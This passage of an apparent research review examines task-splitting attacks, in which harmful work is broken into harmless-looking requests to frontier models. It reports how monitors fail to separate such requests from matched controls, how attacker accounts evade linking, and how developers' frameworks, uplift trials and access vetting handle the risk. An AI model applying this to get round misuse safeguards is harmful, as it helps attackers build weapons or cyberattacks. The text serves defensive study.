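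The formula assumes that the attacker has no other way to complete a task and that each harmless request counts towards only one piece of one task. It also assumes that the provider recognises the pieces perfectly, has unlimited memory and computing power, and knows which piece of each task the fewest people want, so a real monitor facing the same traffic can't do better than the formula predicts. The result depends on the assumption that nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from harmless ones, which favours the attacker.

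A monitor refuses a much smaller share of all harmless requests than of matched controls. In one of the paper's simulated traffic mixes, matched controls made up only 0.061% of harmless requests. With that mix, a monitor that recognised every piece could stop all the tasks in one test set while refusing about 0.016% of harmless requests, which many providers would probably accept. Sun and colleagues prefer the share of matched controls because adding unrelated traffic lowers any monitor's overall refusal rate without changing whom it turns away. That is a fair reason, but a provider deciding how many refusals it can accept needs both figures, and nobody knows the real traffic mix.

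### The test on 91 programming tasks

Sun and colleagues used the 91 programming tasks and 365 pieces of functionality described earlier. Language models wrote harmless requests for the same pieces, set in ordinary working contexts. A request counted as a matched control only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The researchers added 720,000 unrelated requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

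They treated a monitor as usable if it blocked at most 1% of matched controls and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. They set each monitor's threshold on one group of tasks and measured the results on 21 other tasks. For each piece, they rotated which request counted as the attacker's, so a monitor could not succeed by recognising a particular wording. The table gives the results for one attempt per piece, in percent.

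| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Matched controls blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6 | 1.32 | 0 |
| General safety filter | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters across accounts | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Judge with descriptions of the tasks | 94.4 | 1.38 | 0 |
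| Neutral record of each request | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison with the 365 known pieces | 93.9 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Exact knowledge of every piece | 0 | 22.3 | 0 |

The best monitor within both limits, the one with a running summary, left the attacker with a 97.6% success rate. It blocked 0.65% of the attacker's requests and 0.64% of the matched controls, so it barely distinguished attackers from controls. By the formula, an ideal provider that blocked 0.64% of the controls at random would have done slightly better, leaving a success rate of about 96%. The three monitors that stopped more attacks did so by blocking too many matched controls.

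The last row shows what perfect recognition would achieve. This monitor uses the researchers' own list of which piece each request supplies, and it blocks any request that would complete a task. With one record for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked 22.3% of the matched controls, which is more than the theoretical minimum because it has to decide on each request before later ones arrive. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no matched controls, but attacks spread over unconnected accounts always succeeded. The researchers also calculated that a monitor with information on who combines the answers would stop every attack without blocking any harmless requests.

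Further measurements support the view that the monitors mainly lack information about users, not an understanding of the requests. Five of eight scoring methods could distinguish requests for the relevant pieces from unrelated requests, with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99. When the methods had to distinguish the original attack requests from matched controls, the AUCs were close to chance, between 0.49 and 0.54, without the standard 162-character opening that every control shared. Several methods had seemed to distinguish the two almost perfectly before the researchers noticed this opening.

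The pattern also held for 23 tasks of kinds that were new to the monitors. Success rates were still at least 99% with monitors that stayed within both limits. The researchers then used hindsight to choose the best threshold for these tasks, which no real provider could do. This reduced the success rate to 96% when a monitor was allowed to block 1% of matched controls, and to 60% when it was allowed to block 10%.

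The test is weaker evidence about the individual monitors. Three rows of the table show monitors that blocked nothing at the thresholds the procedure selected. All the monitors received only requests, although some of the original designs also read answers. To limit costs, the researchers used a model with only two billion parameters as the judge in four of the monitors. Those judges read only the first 400 characters of each request, and in nearly all the matched controls the question began after that point. The adapted TwinGate also read only a small part of each request, but it still had no useful threshold after the researchers fixed this. Better versions of the monitors would probably recognise the pieces more reliably, but the formula would still apply wherever nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from a harmless one.

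No one knows whether real traffic is like that. The tasks are synthetic, and a single company's models wrote 98% of the matched controls. Real engineers might give more context than an attacker when they ask for a piece of code, or ask different follow-up questions. No public data set shows whose answers end up together, so Sun and colleagues had to construct that part of the traffic too. They present their results as evidence of how the problem works, not as an estimate of how often attacks on a real service would succeed.

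### When harmless users form recognisable groups

A provider has a much better chance of defending against the attack if it can recognise harmless users. Suppose the people who regularly need a certain routine work for a few software companies and request it repeatedly from the same accounts. The provider can then allow requests from those accounts and block the attacker's request if it comes from an unfamiliar one. Each group of regular customers may also be blocked at first, but it is new only once, so the share of harmless requests blocked falls as the group sends more.

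Sun and colleagues calculated the difference using the same 91 tasks and one attempt per piece. When all the harmless requests for a piece came from one stable group, the provider could stop every task while blocking about 0.8% of matched controls. When every harmless user was as unfamiliar as the attacker, stopping every task meant blocking 17.5%. The researchers also simulated hundreds of groupings between these extremes. With 1% of matched controls blocked, the attacker's median success rate was 80%. It was as low as 36% in the twentieth of cases most favourable to the provider and above 90% in the least favourable twentieth.

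A monitor's value therefore depends partly on facts about a provider's customers that a benchmark can't measure. A service sold mainly to companies under long contracts is closer to the favourable extreme than a free chatbot with many new users every day. Even in the favourable case, the errors affect newcomers, such as a student or a small firm using the service for the first time. Repeated attempts also weaken the advantage, and enough of them eliminate it.

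### How well accounts can be hidden

The proof allows the provider to use every visible connection between accounts, so the proof's practical importance depends on how many connections remain visible, and the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three AI companies used to collect Claude's answers to train their own models. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A well-funded organisation can therefore open many accounts.

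Yet Anthropic did connect the accounts, using IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In some cases, other companies had also observed the same actors. But these operations generated more than 16 million exchanges, many of them highly repetitive. The tasks in Sun and colleagues' paper need four pieces each on average, which would leave far fewer traces. Anthropic also can't count the accounts it failed to connect. Brown and colleagues report that their cross-account monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

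The text of the requests can also reveal who wrote them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested services that forward users' requests to a model without the users' names or internet addresses. The researchers took real conversations with known authors, treated the most recent quarter as anonymous, and tried to match these to the earlier ones by comparing their content numerically. They matched at least one conversation correctly for 50% to 75% of about 30 users of coding agents, and for up to 10% of a much larger group of chatbot users. Random guessing achieved at most 5% for the coding agent users and 1% for the chatbot users.

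This weakens the assumption that accounts can be completely unconnected, but it doesn't give providers a usable monitor. At these settings, the method also wrongly matched 10% of users who had no earlier conversations on record, which is far too many false alarms when attackers are rare. Even a correct match shows only that one person wrote two conversations, so it doesn't link people who write separately and share the answers. Pham and colleagues present their result as a threat to privacy. A provider that used the technique against attackers could also identify people who chose an anonymous service to ask about an illness or a legal problem.

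### Remedies outside the proof

The proof covers only what a provider can derive from its record of requests and accounts. Sun and colleagues list measures that add other information or limit what users can do with the answers, including verified identity, payment, limits on use and restricted tools. They tested none of these measures.

Verifying users' identities would let a provider collect each person's requests in one record. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes identity checks specifically as a defence against splitting. Most answers would remain open to everyone. For sensitive categories, the service would refuse by default and tell users which check to pass, such as an identity check for moderately risky laboratory methods or a biosafety certificate for more dangerous knowledge. An attacker would then need real credentials instead of a harmless-sounding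 question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares such vetting to the checks that banks make on new customers. Anthropic already requests a government photo ID for some uses, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

The burden that verification places on users depends on the field. Wybitul estimates that even a badly calibrated system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. Programming is a much more common use of language models, and the pieces in the 91 tasks are routine functions that many developers need, so similar checks there would affect far more people. Wybitul acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work requires.

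Knowing who sent each request would not be enough, because the monitor must still detect when one person's requests add up to something harmful. Sun and colleagues gave a 35-billion-parameter model small sets of requests and asked it whether each set completed a harmful task. The model reached an AUC of 0.76, and to catch every set that completed a harmful task, it would have had to flag 48% of the other sets too. Verified users can also share answers with one another or take some of their questions to another company.

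Verification has drawbacks even when it works. It ties sensitive questions to real names, which creates a record that a government could demand or a thief could steal. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic may also request biometric data from some individual subscribers. Researchers in countries without the required certificates could lose access, so Wybitul suggests that providers review their cases individually.

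*Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a way to reduce the loss of privacy. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The holder can then prove to a service, without revealing their name, that they have a valid credential which nobody has used there before. This would make it hard for one person to open thousands of accounts, though they could still open more than one by getting credentials from several issuers. The privacy protection also prevents services from using the credential to link a person's activity on different sites, so providers can't use it to detect a task split between them.

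A provider can instead control the tools that its models use. If a coding agent works only in an isolated environment run by the provider, the provider can see which programs users assemble and run there, which it can't tell from the requests alone. It can also limit an agent's access to systems that the customer has authorised. These controls don't stop users from copying answers and combining them elsewhere, and developers usually need to take their code away and connect it to their own systems. The more freely they can do this, the less the provider learns about how the code is used.

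## How developers and governments test for misuse by combinations of models

Providers learn so little about what users do with their models' answers that testing before release matters a lot. AI companies describe this testing in two main kinds of document. A safety framework defines the dangerous capabilities a company looks for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. A system card gives the test results for a particular model. In 2024 Jones and colleagues observed that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had policies for assessing how individual models could be misused. They recommended that developers also test combinations of models, and keep testing for as long as a model is in use.

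### Anthropic's standard and the evidence behind it

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets thresholds for four kinds of catastrophic risk. One threshold applies to AI systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to produce known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a system make a strong argument that its products will not make individuals and small teams who use them significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

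This standard is broad enough to cover splitting, because it concerns the harm people cause rather than the text a model produces. A team that built a weapon from harmless answers would count against the developer just as much as a team that used a jailbreak. But the evidence Anthropic expects for such an argument is narrower. The company mentions restrictions on the model's behaviour, quick detection of violations, and a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably get around these measures. A developer could establish all of this without learning how much the permitted answers help someone cause harm.

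The standard is also a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but doesn't guarantee that it will. The company commits to keeping its filters, access controls, jailbreak testing and security at least as strong as they are now.

Anthropic also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with capability tests for each model covered and an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards. It must publish an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The listed triggers do not include another company's release of a better orchestrator. The next scheduled report could take such a release into account, but it could be up to six months away. Open-weight models have recently taken about that long to catch up with closed ones on cybersecurity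 tasks.

A model reaches the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if it can substitute for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. Splitting is one reason for this worry, since a model could supply part of the missing expertise and other models or people the rest, even if none of them could substitute for an expert alone.

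The framework's main thresholds cover four risks but not cybersecurity, an omission thezvi calls odd. The experiments that most clearly show a weak agent gaining from a consultant are in cybersecurity. Anthropic does test its models' cyber skills and reports the results in its system cards.

### How Anthropic assesses harmless-looking questions

In a Risk Report from February 2026, Anthropic listed eight ways someone might get sustained help with a known biological or chemical weapon. Most involve jailbreaks, stolen models or abuse of special access. The last is decomposition, in which the attacker uses none of these but gains significantly from asking about "seemingly benign topics". Anthropic considered this unlikely to work because it had designed its classifier guards (separate models that check requests and answers) to limit such tactics. It cited no test to support this judgement, although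 the public version of the report omits one of the eight ways and one of the safeguards.

A filter can limit pure decomposition only by also blocking some of the harmless pieces. Anthropic described its refusal lines as "quite broad", and it later launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which it expected to frustrate many legitimate users. Blocking almost all programming questions would turn away far more people, so Anthropic's reasoning about weapons doesn't apply to cyberattacks. The Microsoft experiments also give some reason for caution about biology, because consultation raised the orchestrator's scores even with GPT-5.5's strict filters. But the experiments did not test Anthropic's filters on biology, so they don't refute its judgement.

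Anthropic expects a non-expert attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work across a whole subject and leave the model's abilities intact. Someone who splits the task would also need many answers, but no jailbreak. In this respect, Anthropic's assumption makes splitting more of a concern, although a long series of requests would also give a stateful monitor more evidence.

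### A trial with the safeguards removed

Anthropic's February report also includes a trial that comes closer to measuring how much permitted answers could help. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% and participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, though every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger safeguards was 2.8 times. The reported margin of 13 points corresponds to ratios from about 2.0 to 3.0, so it was unclear whether the model was above or below the threshold, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards.

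The participants used a model without safeguards and could ask for anything, so similar people who split the task into harmless questions should have gained no more from the same model. This limit applies only to people who work in the same way. An automated orchestrator can send far more questions and test the answers, but it may fail at things that people find easy.

The bigger limitation is that the control group had no open-weight model with its refusals removed, which a real attacker could easily get. The difference between the groups therefore measures how much Claude helps someone who otherwise has only the internet, and probably overstates misuse uplift.

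Anthropic did not repeat the trial for its more capable Claude Opus 4.6. The company gives every model at least as capable as Opus 4 the stronger safeguards anyway, and reserves the expensive trials for less capable models that might not need those safeguards. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it means that the trials don't measure how much help the newest models would give.

Anthropic keeps weaker safeguards on its less capable models because it believes they would add little risk even if anyone could use them without restriction. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 42% in the same kind of trial. This argument covers a person who splits a task using only that model, since splitting can't get them more than unrestricted use would, but it doesn't cover what the model adds to a capable open-weight agent. In the 2024 experiments, Claude 3 Haiku was sometimes almost as useful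 a consultant as the much stronger Opus.

### What system cards measure

The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, reports results for single requests, longer conversations, agents and jailbreaks. These tests mostly measure whether the model helps with a recognisably harmful request, or how well it can perform a dangerous task itself. In one test, for example, a version of the model with reduced safety training had to plan and run a simulated influence campaign from start to finish.

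Two results show why refusal rates are a poor measure of the model's value as a consultant. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison. It also refused malicious requests least often. Developers would naturally try to make the model refuse more malicious requests while keeping its helpfulness on the other tasks, which is good for customers. But an orchestrator sends harmless or dual-use requests, so a model could improve on both measures and become a better consultant for attackers.

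A more direct test would be to give the new model's answers to several open-weight orchestrators and report how many more tasks the orchestrators complete with them. Developers could model the test on the four conditions used by Russinovich and colleagues. They could publish the result beside the refusal rates and name the orchestrators, because the result would soon be out of date.

### OpenAI's frameworks and public rules

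OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also starts from what a model can do. It tracks three areas of "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm", including biology and chemistry. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. This second document sets risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The tiers classify risks by type of harm, and a combination of models could cause any of these types. They therefore don't exclude splitting, but they don't ensure that anyone tests for it.

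The EU Code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet the EU AI Act's legally binding duties for the most capable models. It lists interactions with other AI models among the possible sources of large-scale risk, and leaves developers considerable freedom in how they test. It therefore gives companies a reason to consider combinations of models, but does not prescribe an experiment in which a weak model consults a strong one. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of its guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, in January 2025. This guidance is also voluntary, and it encourages developers to consider what a model adds to the tools people already have.

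### The dispute over marginal risk

People have long disagreed about that comparison with existing tools. Jones and colleagues cite two groups of researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that developers should assess a model's marginal risk (the risk it adds to what is already available) rather than its absolute risk. Critics of strict release rules can then object that weak models, search engines and human skill already supply the harmless parts of most harmful tasks. If so, a frontier model that answers harmless questions adds very little risk.

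The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Let *v*(*M*) be the success rate of an attacker who makes the best use of a set of available models *M*. Releasing another model *m* then adds

*v*(*M* with *m*) − *v*(*M*).

The table shows the marginal risk of three possible releases, based on the success rates in the crossword example and assuming that the attacker makes one attempt.

| Already available | New release | Success before | Success after | Marginal risk |
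|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Frontier model | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| Frontier model | Weak model | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both | Second, equally good frontier model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The frontier model adds nothing if it is released before the weak one, and 0.425 if it is released afterwards. A release that a developer correctly judged safe can therefore become dangerous when another company releases a model. Without rejecting the idea of marginal risk, Jones and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model's marginal risk could be large, and that testing the model by itself will not reveal it.

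The last row of the table supports the critics, because a second frontier model doesn't help attackers who already have one. But it also shows a weakness in relying on marginal risk alone. If two companies offer equally good consultants, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not lower the attacker's success rate, even though withdrawing both would lower it from 45% to 2.5%.

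According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic also allows itself to argue from marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose, but it must publish its estimate of the absolute risk. If it considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to proceed, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain the benefits of continuing. When the argument is a major part of the justification, the company's board and its oversight trust must approve the report.

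For its threshold on new kinds of weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. With this fixed baseline, a new model doesn't look safer just because rivals have released theirs. But the comparison doesn't measure how much danger one company could prevent by withholding its own model. A developer deciding on a release therefore needs to compare its model with others already available, to see how much of the danger it controls, as well as with the 2023 baseline, to see how much has accumulated.

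### What evidence would settle it

The results described earlier support each side in different cases. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, gained nothing from GPT-5 on the biology questions, as the critics would expect. The larger Gemma model solved eight more cybersecurity exercises with GPT-5.5 than alone, as Jones and colleagues would expect. But Russinovich and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 only with having no consultant. Gemma might have solved some of those eight exercises with a search engine or a second open-weight model instead.

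Running those alternatives on the same tasks would take fairly little work. If a freely available substitute recovered all eight exercises, GPT-5.5 would have added nothing beyond it on those exercises. If it recovered none, the critics would have to explain why the existing sources of help had not been enough. The substitute should get the same number of questions and attempts as the frontier model. The comparison should also include repeated runs without any help, since some exercises may succeed on a second try by chance.

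Testing people would require a separate trial, because much of the argument is about human skill. One group could have the internet, a second could also have the best open-weight model with its refusals removed, and a third could have both plus a safeguarded frontier model. The difference between the second and third groups would measure misuse uplift for people. Neither Anthropic's trial nor the laboratory trial described earlier made that comparison, because their control groups had only the internet.

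Such a trial would need about 200 people in each group, more than the laboratory trial had in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%. It should include participants with different levels of skill, because a frontier model might help someone with moderate skill a lot but add little for an expert or for a novice who can't carry out the instructions. Even a clear result would apply only to the models and tasks tested. A convincing answer would therefore come from smaller automated tests repeated after major releases, with an occasional human trial to check whether they predict what people can do.

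### Access for vetted users

Developers also use measures that depend less on recognising a harmful request. The most developed is to give different users different levels of access. Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. This lets Anthropic block more requests from the public while still serving some of the researchers who would otherwise lose access. Anthropic had released version 5.1 in the same two forms.

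Before that, Anthropic granted exemptions from its classifier guards case by case. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and that a few hundred other users had them. Its service for US government staff with security clearances needed no classifier guards. Since November 2025, large organisations have received exemptions only for named employees who need them. Anthropic considered it unlikely, though "not implausible", that an attacker would gain approval or steal a trusted customer's access. It expected to grant more exemptions over time.

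These figures count the people with access but don't measure how much misuse the vetting has prevented. There is clearer evidence of a failure in vetting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the August 2026 Risk Report, reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors for 11 months, until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had this access, several times the number of exemptions Anthropic had listed in February outside its government service. Outside vendors had screened many of them only weakly. The lapse doesn't show that any contractor tried to build a weapon, but vetting can't protect a route to the model that the company forgets to include.

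Vetting also does little about requests that remain open to everyone. An orchestrator can get a routine piece of code from the public version without applying for access. Identity checks could help connect such requests, but only if they covered all users.

### Sharing information and watching for misuse

Companies can also combine what they observe. Anthropic (2026) shared intelligence from its misuse cases with authorities and industry partners where it considered this appropriate. The best evidence that sharing helps is the influence operation described earlier, which OpenAI could connect to a known actor only after Anthropic published details. That is one success involving an identifiable group, and it doesn't show how often sharing would expose someone who asks several companies a few ordinary questions. Routinely sharing users' requests might expose such a person, but it would also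 give other companies many innocent people's conversations.

Almost all the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved the more capable Fable and Mythos class. The stronger safeguards on those models may be working. It is equally possible that Anthropic released them too recently for much misuse to appear, or that investigators fail to detect misuse made up of harmless requests.

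Anthropic also pays outside firms to search criminal forums for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. This can reveal when people are selling ways around the safeguards, but a person who only asks permitted questions has no need to buy anything. In 2025 the company also planned to check conversations after they took place, when it could analyze them more slowly and thoroughly. By February 2026, it had made this a lower priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. This suggests that a company needs a plan for investigating alerts before it adds another monitor. It doesn't show that delayed checks would fail against split tasks, because these checks were meant to find jailbreaks.

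### Making refusals harder to remove

The remaining option is to weaken the attacker's own model. Developers of open-weight models could train refusals that are harder to remove, as Russinovich and colleagues suggest, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model contains less of it. Anthropic removed some such data when it trained Claude Opus 4.6, and reported that this somewhat reduced the model's abilities in biology. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and Anthropic warned that a sophisticated attacker with Opus 4.6's weights could plausibly undo the effect through further training.

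Removing knowledge would also be less effective against an orchestrator than against an attacker using one model. The orchestrator can get missing facts from a consultant, and developers want their models to have the planning skills this requires. Hardened refusals would be more useful because they would stop the orchestrator from pursuing the harmful goal at all. Such work has so far shown little sign of reducing the supply of unrestricted models. Uploads of these models rose sharply after November 2025, and an attacker can keep using any copy already downloaded.
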